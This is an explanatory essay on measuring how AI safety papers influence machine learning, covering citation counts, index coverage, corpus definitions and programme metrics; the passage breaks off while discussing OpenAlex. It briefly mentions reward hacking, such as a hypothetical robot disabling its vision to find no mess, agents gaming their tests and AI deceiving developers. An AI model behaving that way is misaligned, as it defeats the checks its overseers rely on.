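# Measuring the influence of AI safety papers on machine learning by citations, later use and conference acceptance

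## What field influence means and how safety research is published

AI safety research is about how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Much of it is published as machine learning papers, and the people who write them usually hope to change what other machine learning researchers work on or how they work. People mostly try to measure whether this happens by counting things such as citations, conference acceptances, or later papers that use their methods.

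*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design of a machine learning system. It illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (negative side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It might try a new mopping strategy on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or carry office habits onto a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift). The fifth problem, scalable oversight, arises when people can check the robot's work only occasionally. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask about every object.

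Later researchers knew *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and wrote about it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls its scheme "commonly cited" and compares three of the problems with real cases to find what the scheme leaves out. A large survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), includes the paper in its reference list, still as a preprint seven years after it came out. These citations don't establish that the list changed machine learning, because researchers may have cited it only for its definitions, without working on anything they would otherwise have left alone.

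### Attention, influence, importance and what would have happened anyway

A paper's "impact" can mean at least four things. *Attention* is how many people read, share or mention the paper. *Field influence* is how much the paper changes what other machine learning researchers study, use or believe. *Importance* is how much the paper contributes to making AI systems safe, whether or not anyone cites it. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had written the paper.

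Field influence and counterfactual impact are easy to run together, since both are about causes. Suppose a student reads *Concrete Problems* in 2016 and starts a thesis on reward hacking because of it. That is field influence, plainly. Now suppose that without the paper she would have come across a similar one six months later and started the same thesis then. The influence was still real (this paper is the one that moved her) but the counterfactual impact on her work is a six-month head start. In symbols,

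$$\text{counterfactual impact} = Y_{\text{with}} - Y_{\text{without}},$$

where Y is whatever one cares about. It could be the number of researchers working on reward hacking in 2020, in which case the subtraction is about the field, or it could be some measure of how safe deployed systems are, in which case it is about safety. With enough patience one can estimate the first term. Nobody ever observes the second.

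*Concrete Problems* gives some basis for guessing which later research would have happened without it. Amodei and colleagues wrote that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable literature, and much of their discussion of those topics reviews it. Most later work on distributional shift would probably have happened without the paper. They found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, so the case that the paper made a real difference is stronger there, though not conclusive, because they credit an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents" and describe reward hacking as a generalisation of an older problem. They also pointed to trends that would make all these problems more pressing, such as the rise of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) and growing autonomy. Those trends, rather than the paper, could explain any later growth in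 research.

An indicator is something countable that people take as a sign of field influence. Each indicator records one kind of act. A citation, for instance, records that a later author put the paper in a reference list. The count goes up by one whether the paper redirected two years of that author's work or only supported an opening claim that safety matters. Influence can also leave nothing to count, as when a researcher abandons a project after reading a blog post and never mentions the post in print.

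Citations, later use and conference acceptance are even weaker measures of a paper's importance than of its influence. A demonstration that some training method fails in rare but dangerous cases might matter a great deal and interest only forty people. Another paper might supply a tool that half the field adopts because it makes models cheaper to train, yet have no effect on safety. Even a careful count of what people did can't show what they would have done without the paper.

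Indicators are still informative, because researchers rarely change course over a paper that neither they nor anyone around them has heard of. A near-total lack of attention is therefore decent evidence that a paper had little influence, though a lot of attention is much weaker evidence that it had a lot.

### Where safety research appears

Where researchers release their work affects what an indicator can record. Most machine learning papers appear first on arXiv, a public server for preprints, which are papers that authors post before or without peer review. Anyone can read and cite a preprint as soon as it appears.

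The major venues are three annual conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which do for machine learning roughly what leading journals do for other sciences. In peer review, several other researchers read, score and comment on each submission, and the organisers then accept or reject it. Acceptance means that a few reviewers found the work sound and interesting enough; they do not normally rerun the experiments. The conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single topic. Workshops review submissions more lightly, and many let authors submit the same work to a main conference later, so "presented at NeurIPS" can mean that a paper was accepted by the main conference or only by a workshop.

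Conferences are slow by the standards of the field. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said the wait is about three months even for the fastest ones. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, added that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. If he is right, much of the attention to prominent papers comes before the conference, so acceptance can't have caused it.

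AI companies also release research on their own web pages, sometimes alongside a paper and sometimes in place of one, and each company decides what to release. A former OpenAI employee anonymously told Transformer about a review process in which policy, communications and legal staff scrutinised papers and blog posts. He said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigour, and that the prospect of failing the review put people off starting certain projects. This is one person's account of one company, but if other companies work at all similarly, the published record is already a filtered sample of their research. Research that stayed inside a company could be important even though it had no chance to influence the wider field.

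Many alignment researchers also post results on LessWrong, a community forum, and argue about them in the comments. The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, where new members must earn the trust of existing ones. Researchers who post on either forum get quick discussion without formal review.

The same idea can spread by several of these routes. *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the home page of MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, gives examples from its alumni. Nina Panickssery's paper on steering the Llama 2 language model won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a conference on language processing. Hobbhahn, an earlier fellow, published several pieces of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) on LessWrong. A count of the fellowship's conference papers would include Panickssery's paper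 but omit Hobbhahn's posts.

### Citations, indexes and the h-index

A citation is a reference in one document to another, normally listed at the end. A citation index is a database that records which documents cite which. The main ones are Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science. A paper's citation count is the number of documents in an index that cite it, so a paper's count can differ between indexes.

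The h-index is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. A small organisation with five papers, cited 100, 40, 5, 3 and 1 times, has an h-index of 3, because four papers have at least three citations but only three have at least four. If the top paper went from 100 citations to 10,000, the h-index would still be 3. The h-index also cannot exceed the number of papers, and citations accumulate over time, so it favours whoever has been publishing longest. The University of Helsinki's guide for researchers, *Number of citations and impact of publications*, warns that the h-index can hide a major work and that it favours long careers. The first problem is more serious for safety research, because a group could plausibly owe nearly all of its influence to one paper.

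### The missing boundary around "safety paper"

To count citations to safety research, rather than to a single paper such as *Concrete Problems*, someone must first decide which papers qualify as safety research. Their inclusion rule determines the set of papers, called a corpus.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining the field as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, though simple and appealing, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations themselves talk about it. The history of the name also makes the field harder to define. According to the essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, whose author belongs to the community worried about human extinction from AI, people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 partly to make that worry respectable, by widening it to include problems such as preventing self-driving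 car crashes. The essay gives *Concrete Problems* as an example. This is an insider's interpretation of other people's motives, but it fits a passage in the paper where Amodei and colleagues write that a productive discussion of accidents doesn't require extreme scenarios about superintelligence.

People who build corpora therefore write their own rules, which differ a lot. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, chose a broad definition. It covers work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including research on robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment with human values. Staff at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO's developers then wrote rough automatic rules, based largely on keywords, and kept those whose flags were correct at least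 74% of the time. They used the output of these rules to train a classifier, which they ran on all the English-language AI articles in their database. ETO's figures count the articles that this classifier labelled as safety research, and ETO asks readers to treat the figures as estimates.

ETO's definition also ordinarily excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly define questions for future work are less likely to qualify. *Concrete Problems*, one of the best-known papers in the field, lists open problems and suggests experiments. It also reviews earlier work, which counts in its favour, but it looks borderline at best, so even this broad definition might omit it.

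For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, which mostly hold peer-reviewed work, for papers with an AI term and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers, then screened them all by hand and kept 383. Each paper had to include the need for safe AI in its stated motivation and offer something beyond a single application. The largest group deals with noise and outliers in data, for example how to classify well when some training labels are wrong. Many researchers who do this work probably don't think of it as AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their method may miss important preprints and doesn't cover forum discussions.

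A narrower rule would count only papers that nobody would have written without concern about highly advanced AI. It would exclude most work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model, because many people study them for ordinary security reasons. Anyone applying the rule would also have to guess at researchers' motives.

The choice affects every total and average calculated from the corpus. Many people care about robustness and interpretability for reasons unrelated to safety, so a corpus that includes these topics will look better connected to mainstream machine learning than one that excludes them. A finding that "safety papers" are well cited could therefore be due mostly to the inclusion rule.

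### Who relies on these measures

Donors have used paper and citation totals to compare safety organisations. A donor presumably wants to know how much safer AI would become with the money than without it. This is a counterfactual question about importance, whereas citation totals come closest to measuring attention.

Fellowships use these measures to report results. MATS, for example, advertises an organisational h-index of 59. It has also used publication data to study its own admissions. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that application forms moderately predict which fellows go on to publish. Given one fellow who later published and one who did not, the statistical model ranked them correctly 72 to 78% of the time, though on small samples and on the same data that MATS had used to fit it. The analysis calls publication a narrow outcome and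 warns that recent cohorts have had less time to publish. Fellows in one recent cohort averaged 2.2 citations after about six months, while those in an older cohort averaged 33.0 after about two years. The analysis still recommends keeping a score for applicants' publication record in the next round of selection.

Following that recommendation would raise a programme's citation total but might not increase its counterfactual impact. If a programme picks people who already publish a lot, its alumni will publish a lot whether or not the programme taught them anything.

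Researchers also use citation counts, usually less formally, to decide what to read, which then influences what they think is worth working on. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used them to choose the representative papers for each type of risk in their review. This is a sensible shortcut, but it can also make well-known papers even better known. Other fields rely on citations too. In Physics Today's *How should bibliometrics be used in assessing research quality*, the geophysicist Marcia McNutt says that scientists in general are assessed largely by publication counts, citations and numbers derived from them, and considers this a poor way to judge young researchers in particular.

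Citation counts are the easiest evidence of field influence to collect. Comparing indexes, adding the forum posts and web pages that indexes miss, and checking how many citations come from inside a small community can refine them. Reading the citing papers takes longer but shows why they cite the work. Another kind of evidence is later use of a method or a benchmark, which is a shared test with a fixed way of scoring. Benchmarks are unusually important in this field. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a study of AI research from 1956 to 2021, describes how they came to drive the field, whereas other sciences have traditionally relied on peer review and citation. Conference acceptance records the opinion of a few reviewers at one moment. Expert judgement is the main check on whether influential work is also important.

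## Citation counts and what they show about safety research

ETO has found more than once that articles in its broad safety corpus average more citations than AI articles in general. *The state of global AI safety research* covers about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, which averaged 33 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles. *Still a drop in the bucket* covers about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Their average had fallen to 28, while the AI average was still 16.

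The newest edition, which ETO announced in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, covers 2019 to 2024. Its safety tables, in *AI safety*, give citation averages by country and organisation, and ETO has matching tables for AI as a whole. All nine countries in both sets of tables have a higher average for safety than for AI as a whole. Companies don't show the same pattern.

| Articles with at least one author from | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article | Ratio |
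|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 1.42 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 1.59 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 | 1.19 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 1.11 |
| Amazon | 59.0 | 44.7 | 1.32 |
| Tencent | 73.6 | 65.6 | 1.12 |
| Microsoft | 99.7 | 104.7 | 0.95 |
| IBM | 45.0 | 48.0 | 0.94 |
| Meta | 70.5 | 112.2 | 0.63 |
| Nvidia | 61.2 | 102.7 | 0.60 |

### Why the average safety article looks well cited

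The average AI article is a poor baseline for judging influence on machine learning, because a safety article can get more citations than average even if machine learning researchers ignore it. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database, a classifier identifies AI articles in every discipline. Nearly 200,000 of the articles from 2019 to 2024, about a tenth of the total, apply AI to medicine. The State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, is one of the ten companies with the most AI articles, and its 1,834 articles average 10.4 citations.

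The company rows are probably a fairer comparison, since the same employer's researchers wrote both sets of articles. At Meta and Nvidia, the safety articles have far fewer citations than the company's other AI work. Both companies have published some extremely popular general-purpose research, so the lower counts don't mean the safety articles failed, but they do suggest that much of the worldwide gap comes from which articles are in the comparison group.

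Geography also helps explain why safety articles have a higher citation average. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, 40% of safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors, compared with 18% of AI articles. American articles receive more citations than most in either group, so safety would have a higher average even if safety articles and AI articles from the same country were cited equally often.

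The citation figures also depend on how ETO defines safety research. When ETO looked for prominent, fast-growing clusters in its safety corpus, it found work on data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of inputs unlike the training data. Doctors, lawyers and social scientists have their own reasons to cite papers on fairness and explanation. Research on whether a future AI system would deceive its developers is at most a small part of the corpus, so the comparison of 28 with 16 does not show how influential that research is.

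ETO's classifier also makes mistakes. On test articles that people had labelled, 73.1% of those it flagged really were about safety by ETO's definition, and it found 79.8% of the ones that were. The people weren't unanimous either: two annotators agreed on 75% of a sample. Nobody knows which way these errors push the average. If the wrongly flagged articles had 16 citations each, like AI articles in general, then the true safety articles in the 2018–2023 corpus would average

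$$\frac{28 - 0.269 \times 16}{0.731} \approx 32.$$

If instead the classifier tends to pick up famous papers from neighbouring topics, the true average is below 28.

### Averages and typical papers

Citations are very unevenly distributed across papers, and an average hides this. For example, if ten papers had 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 470 citations, the mean would be 50 but the median, or middle value, would be 3. Nine of the ten papers would be below the mean, and none would have close to 50 citations.

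ETO's tables contain no medians, but they list the most cited tenth of articles separately, so one can estimate roughly how unevenly citations are distributed. The United States has 1,643 safety articles in that top tenth, which average 235.3 citations each and hold about 68% of all citations to American safety articles. The other 10,186 average about 18, compared with 48.1 for all American safety articles.

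A few highly cited articles apparently don't explain the whole gap between safety and AI. The same arithmetic for American AI articles leaves an average of about 10.5 citations outside the top tenth, and safety articles outside their own top tenth average more than that. The comparison is rough, because ETO picks the top tenth separately for each subject. The highly cited articles raise both averages, but something broader, most likely the mix of topics and authors, keeps the safety articles ahead.

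### Age, growth and the normalised count

Average citations per safety article fell from 33 to 28 between ETO's first two editions, probably because more of the articles were recent rather than because interest in safety research declined. Publication of safety articles grew by 312% from 2018 to 2023, with an especially big jump in the last year, and articles from late 2023 had barely had time to collect any citations. The newer articles would lower the average by themselves, though revisions to ETO's data may also have contributed.

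Average citation counts probably make safety research look worse than it should beside AI research, because older articles have had more time to collect citations. From 2019 to 2024, the yearly number of American safety articles rose by 66%, compared with 35% for American AI articles. In China, the increases were 365% and 119%. Safety articles are therefore newer on the whole, and would have a lower average even if both groups attracted citations equally fast.

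Growth has an opposite effect on older papers. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers one year and 2,000 the next, and each new paper cites ten from the year before. The older papers receive 20,000 citations between them, or 20 each. Had the field stayed the same size they would have received 10 each, from authors who behaved in exactly the same way. With r references per paper and a yearly growth rate of g, the average is

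$$r(1+g).$$

By ETO's count, the number of articles published each year on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. An early paper on language model safety therefore had a rapidly growing number of potential citers, whatever the paper's merits.

A normalised citation count is an attempt to correct for age and field together. It divides a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year:

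$$\text{normalised count} = \frac{c}{\mu_{f,y}}$$

Here c is the paper's citation count and μ is the average count for papers in field f and year y. For example, a hypothetical 2019 paper with 600 citations, in a field where papers from that year average 40, has a normalised count of 600/40 = 15. A hypothetical 2024 paper from the same field has 90 citations, but the average for its year is 5, so its normalised count is higher, at 90/5 = 18.

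That reversal depends on an uncertain average. If the true average for 2024 were 6 instead of 5, the newer paper would also score 15 and the two would tie. Errors of this size are easy to make because averages for recent years are small and databases are slow to add the latest papers. The choice of field is even less certain. A paper about detecting lies in language models might belong with all AI articles or only with those on language models, and if the second group averages 15 citations for 2024, the score drops from 18 to 6. Skew also affects the average, since a few papers with very many citations can raise μ for all the others.

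ETO instead calculates a percentile, the share of articles from the same year that have fewer citations than a given article. One very highly cited article hardly changes the percentile of any other. The percentile corrects for an article's age but not for differences between fields, because ETO compares each article with all others from that year, including those in chemistry and history.

### A database for donors, and the argument about AugMix

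In 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel built a bibliographic database of research on the safety of transformative AI, which is roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors compare safety organisations and to give later reviewers of the field a base to work from. Their database is much narrower than ETO's corpus. To be included, a paper had to contribute something substantive to making transformative AI go well, and they excluded anything that people would probably have written without that concern.

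The core of the database is about 360 journal articles, conference papers, books, preprints and other formal documents from 2016 to 2020. Each is associated with at least one of 17 organisations that had some focus on safety, such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The database also includes about 570 other items, such as older papers, blog posts and work from elsewhere, but Riedel and Deibel didn't claim to have covered those categories well and mostly left them out of their analysis. They found papers by emailing the organisations and going through the references of existing reviews.

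The researchers counted citations with a plugin that looks up each paper on Google Scholar, and when they noticed that it had confused two papers, they corrected the error by hand. The plugin gave totals without dates, so they couldn't tell whether a paper's citations were recent or old. They chose not to chart citations by year because newer papers had had less time to collect them.

Many papers came from more than one organisation, so Riedel and Deibel divided the credit equally. If a paper has c citations and k organisations, each organisation receives c/k, so a paper by OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI with 120 citations would give 40 to each. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac instead counts a shared article as one whole article for each country or organisation. Under that rule, the same paper would add 120 citations to each organisation's total, or 360 altogether. Equal shares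 avoid this double counting, but Riedel and Deibel acknowledged that they are arbitrary, since one organisation may have done nearly all the work and there was no practical way to find out.

The totals were so uneven that they had to draw their citation chart twice, zooming in the second time to make the smaller organisations visible. They also warned strongly against reading it as a ranking of merit. In their view, citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to importance, just as it is on Twitter. Some organisations were also badly suited to the comparison. MIRI had by then stopped publishing most of its research by default, and one funder on the list did not require researchers to acknowledge its support.

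Even the number of papers was hard to interpret. Technical papers from the listed organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Riedel and Deibel suspected that organisations hadn't yet heard about all of their own researchers' new papers, but then the number of strategy and governance papers should have fallen too, and it didn't. Riedel and Deibel also changed a preprint's date to the year of publication when a journal or conference published it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares, had been available since at least 2017 but is dated 2020, so any citation count normalised by year would overrate it. ETO avoids this problem by keeping the earliest date it finds.

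Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, objected that the database included AugMix but not Common Corruptions and Perturbations, a paper from the same year with the same first author, Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student. AugMix presents a way of training image classifiers on mixtures of altered pictures so that they cope better with unfamiliar ones. Common Corruptions presents a benchmark of images with defects such as noise and blur. It had four times as many citations as AugMix and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. Steinhardt thought the main difference between the papers was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

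Steinhardt added that Hendrycks and Aditi Raghunathan, another PhD student, would be at or near the top in most years if the database held all their safety-relevant work. He admitted he was biased, having written some of it with them. Riedel replied that the database favoured safety organisations rather than large ones, and that he had no efficient way to track individual researchers. He added the missing papers for the time being, but expected to remove Hendrycks's work at the next review. He considered it borderline because it would probably have appeared even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt pointed out that, by that standard, about half of DeepMind's papers would also have to go, and Riedel agreed that he would drop most of them.

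The most cited safety paper of 2019 could be Common Corruptions, by a wide margin, or it could be a different paper, depending on which papers count as safety research.

Steinhardt's next argument seems to me more fundamental than the ranking. It concerned the verification of neural networks, which means proving mathematically that a network stays within certain bounds. Early papers by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, and by Raghunathan and colleagues, offered promising methods that many other researchers took up. Steinhardt expected that if a few people at MIRI had worked on verification instead, and academics had ignored them, the database would have included their papers. The successful papers risked exclusion because they had helped make verification an ordinary academic topic.

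This is a serious fault in the narrow rule for anyone measuring influence on the field, because the more a paper persuades mainstream researchers to take up a problem, the more it looks like something they would have written anyway. Riedel accepted that the rule might be inconsistent, but said he would rather exclude the hypothetical MIRI papers too than judge which early work was notable, since neither he nor Deibel had the technical background. He didn't think high citation counts could settle the question, because he wanted to know whether safety researchers in particular were citing a paper. That is reasonable for a donors' guide to safety research, but someone studying influence on machine learning would want to know about citations from everyone else.

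### What a programme's total can't attribute to it

Organisations also use citation totals to describe their own record. Before an application deadline in January 2026, MATS reported that 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations and an organisational h-index of 37. An announcement for the same deadline gave 7,800 citations and linked to a Google Scholar profile, which MATS also does for its public record. MATS reported over 12,300 citations before a June deadline, and more than 17,000 citations to over 215 papers in August. The h-index has since reached 59.

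Between January and August the number of papers rose by a little over 40%, while citations more than doubled. New papers seldom collect thousands of citations in a few months, so most of the increase probably came from citations to papers already on the list in January. Some may have come from older papers that MATS added late. Either way, the total would have kept rising for a while even if the programme had closed in February.

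An h-index of 37 requires only 37 × 37 = 1,369 of the 7,400 citations, and one very popular paper could have received most of the rest.

Shared work is a bigger problem, because a Google Scholar profile gives full credit for every paper on it and MATS pairs fellows with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other established groups. If a fellow writes a paper with a mentor at Anthropic and academics from two universities, an equal split would give MATS a quarter of the citations. Even that share wouldn't measure what MATS contributed. Without MATS, the mentor might have done the project with a different junior researcher, or the project might never have happened, and the citation total is the same either way.

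A better test would compare fellows with applicants who just missed a place. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and around 120 received offers, so there must be many such applicants with records similar to the fellows'. If they went on to publish almost as much, most of the fellows' citations would be weak evidence of the programme's effect.

In a 2025 survey, MATS asked its alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Better skills may lead to research that nobody else would have done, whereas a stronger résumé may only help a fellow get a job that another good candidate would have filled, leaving the field with much the same research. The alumni chose whether to respond, and MATS treats their answers as subjective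 views, not as a controlled estimate.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tried to estimate counterfactual impact directly when it modelled the value of student courses, workshops and prizes. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY: a year's work by an average machine learning research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. For one participant the formula is

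$$\text{QARYs} = s \cdot a \int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,q(t)\,dt.$$

In this formula, s is a weight for the type of researcher and a is ability. The integral runs over 60 years. Inside it, h is time spent on research, r is the topic's relevance, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is a discount for later work, and q is the chance that the person is still in AI. A programme's benefit is the formula's value with the programme minus its value without it.

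A reader questioned the formula's weights, which value a PhD student's labour at a tenth of a research scientist's. One defence was that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average PhD student, so a tenfold difference might be too small. The formula itself does not use citation counts.

The results depend heavily on that weight. As a baseline, CAIS compared paying a scientist $500,000 for one year with paying a PhD student $250,000 over five years, both to work on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It estimated 84 QARYs for the scientist and 8.7 for the student, or about 170 and 35 per million dollars. If a student's labour were worth half a scientist's instead of a tenth, the student's figure per million dollars would be five times higher, about equal to the scientist's. CAIS called its assumptions first-pass guesses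 and meant the models to support decisions, not determine them.

The citation argument for the weight doesn't work, though, because a citation total adds up a whole career and the model needs the value of a year. Suppose that two people each publish n papers a year and that every paper gains c citations a year. After T years their papers have

$$\frac{ncT^2}{2}$$

citations in total. A scientist with 15 years of publications would have 25 times as many citations as a student with three, though both do equally productive work each year. A tenfold difference would need a career only about 3.2 times as long. Experienced scientists may well achieve ten times as much in a year as students do, but one would have to show it some other way.

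## Why citation databases give different counts for the same safety paper

Citation counts depend on the index used. MATS and the 2020 database for donors both used Google Scholar, which usually gives the highest count of the major indexes. Scopus would have given much lower counts for the same papers, and no count for some of them.

### From a reference list to a count

Suppose a PhD student's arXiv paper on reward hacking cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An index counts this citation only if it includes the student's paper, has the paper's reference list, matches the reference to a record of *Concrete Problems*, and treats different versions of a paper as one work.

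When a preprint cites a safety paper, Google Scholar will probably index the preprint fairly soon, because its software crawls the web and includes almost anything that looks academic. Scopus, owned by Elsevier, and the Web of Science Core Collection cover selected journals, conference proceedings and books but not preprints, so they can count the citation only if the citing paper is formally published. Even then, the count may lag. *A new methodology for comparing Google Scholar and Scopus* (Moed, Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2016) found that Scopus indexed citing articles a median of two months later than Google Scholar, largely because it lacked the references of articles still in press.

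An index can also include a paper but lack its references. Crossref, where publishers register their papers, is a common source of reference lists. But Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2021) explain in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* that some publishers keep their lists closed and preprint servers often deposit none. They describe an earlier study of 25,539 papers, 11% of which had no references in Microsoft Academic, a large free index that has since closed, although Web of Science had references for the same papers. Authors also make mistakes. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) cites *Concrete Problems* in its text but omits it from its reference list, so software that reads only the list will miss the citation.

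Matching is easiest when a reference includes a DOI, a permanent identifier for a document. Authors often cite preprints without one, and some machine learning proceedings have come out with no DOIs. The software then has to compare titles and names. Indexes mostly keep their matching rules secret, but Martín-Martín's team published the rules they used for a similar problem, finding the same citing paper in two databases. If the DOIs didn't settle it, they scored the similarity of the titles from 0 to 1. They accepted a score of at least 0.8 if the title had 30 characters or more, or at least 0.7 if the first author was the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has exactly 30 characters, so it is just long enough for the first rule. A paper retitled between arXiv and the conference could fail both.

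The last step is to merge versions of the same paper. Google Scholar groups the preprint and the conference paper under one count when its software recognises them as the same work. Scopus has a record only for the formally published version. A failed merge can lower a count by splitting the cited paper's citations between two records, or raise it by counting a citing paper twice. Moed and colleagues found double counts in less than 2% of cases, but they studied citations to 36 articles from 12 journals in 2015. Machine learning researchers routinely release a paper both as a preprint and at a conference, so there are more chances to count it twice.

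Leaving version errors aside, if N documents really cite a paper, the index will count about

$$N \cdot a \cdot r \cdot m$$

of them, where a is the share of citing documents that the index includes, r is the share of those with a reference list, and m is the share of references that it matches correctly. An index with a = 0.8, r = 0.9 and m = 0.95 would count 684 of 1,000 citations, even though none of the three shares looks especially bad.

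### An invented paper in three indexes

Different versions of a paper affect its citation count more than that formula suggests. In an invented example, a paper called *Reward Hacking in Coding Agents* appears on arXiv in March. ICML accepts it, and the authors rename it *Agents That Game Their Tests*. Two years later, 200 documents have cited it.

| Citing documents | Cite the arXiv version | Cite the ICML version |
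|---|---|---|
| 90 journal and conference papers | 60 | 30 |
| 80 preprints | 60 | 20 |
| 30 theses and reports | 20 | 10 |

An index that works like Google Scholar at its best includes all 200 documents, merges the two versions and gives a count of 200.

A second index covers papers and preprints but no theses or reports, and it lists the renamed paper as two separate records, one with 120 citations and one with 50. Someone who searches for the ICML title will find the record with 50 citations and may miss the other.

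The third index works like Scopus. It has no preprints, so it can count only the 90 journal and conference papers, and only 30 of those cite the version it has a record for. According to *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the free index of that name, Scopus and Web of Science keep references to documents they don't cover as secondary entries, which an ordinary search doesn't return. An analyst who searched those entries could find the other 60 citations and bring the count to 90.

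The same paper therefore has 200, 120, 50 or 30 citations, even though nobody who cited it made a mistake. The split also affects the h-index. An author with no other papers would have an h-index of 1 in the first index and 2 in the second, which treats the paper as two well-cited papers.

### How far the indexes differ in computer science

The best evidence on real papers comes from two large comparisons. In *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus*, Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues (2019) started from Google Scholar's published list of about ten highly cited papers from 2006 in each of 252 subjects. In April and May 2018 they collected every document that each of the three indexes listed as citing those papers, and matched the lists with the rules described above. Together, the indexes had 2,448,055 citations to the 2,299 papers that all three covered. In mid-2019 the team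 repeated the exercise with six sources and 3,073,351 citations, adding Microsoft Academic, Dimensions (a partly free commercial index) and COCI, which holds only the references that publishers have made open through Crossref.

| Share of known citations to engineering and computer science papers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 93% | 88% |
| Microsoft Academic | not included | 63% |
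| Scopus | 63% | 61% |
| Dimensions | not included | 54% |
| Web of Science | 52% | 48% |
| COCI | not included | 30% |

The percentages are shares of the citations found in at least one index, since nobody has a complete list. Google Scholar's lower share in 2019 doesn't necessarily mean that it got worse, because adding three more sources enlarged the pool of citations.

The researchers also used the 2018 data to compare citation counts for less famous work, the citing documents themselves. In computer science, Google Scholar's counts averaged 3.21 times those in Web of Science and 1.72 times those in Scopus. In chemistry, the ratios were only about 1.3 and 1.2. Computer scientists publish more in places that selective indexes cover poorly, and for that reason alone a computer science paper can have a third as many citations in Web of Science as in Google Scholar.

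These figures are probably underestimates for recent safety papers. The papers studied date from 2006, before arXiv became central to machine learning, and a safety paper from 2023 is likely to get a larger share of its citations from preprints. But the researchers took their papers from Google Scholar's own list, which may have biased the results slightly in its favour.

It's less clear how useful the additional citations are. Across all subjects, 48 to 65% of the citations found only in Google Scholar came from something other than a journal, most often a thesis. The citing documents tended to have few citations themselves, with a median of zero in every broad subject area. These citations may add little when identifying prominent papers. They are more useful for measuring influence on the field, since a student who spends three years extending a safety paper has been influenced by it,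 even if nobody cites the thesis.

Google Scholar and the selective indexes rank papers by citations in mostly the same order. In computer science, the rank correlation with Google Scholar was 0.94 for Scopus and 0.86 for Web of Science, where 1 would mean an identical order. But these correlations include only documents that both indexes cover. A safety paper that exists only as a preprint has no position in the Scopus ranking, so the correlation doesn't account for its omission.

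Google Scholar does not offer bulk downloads, and a query returns at most 1,000 results. The 2019 team wrote a program to collect the citing documents and solved Google Scholar's CAPTCHAs by hand, but for one psychology paper with 54,323 citations they could retrieve only 10,996 of the citing documents. Coverage can also drop suddenly, so a fall in a paper's Google Scholar count may have nothing to do with its readers. In 2019, a technical error apparently removed many citations to the journal *Astronomy & Astrophysics*.

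### OpenAlex and the missing references

Neither comparison included OpenAlex, which the non-profit OurResearch launched in January 2022 to replace the data behind Microsoft Academic. Anyone can download the whole database, which makes it attractive for studying a field. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024) counted the references in 16.8 million records from 2015 to 2022 that had the same DOI in all three indexes. OpenAlex had 586 million references, Web of Science 725 million and Scopus 727 million.

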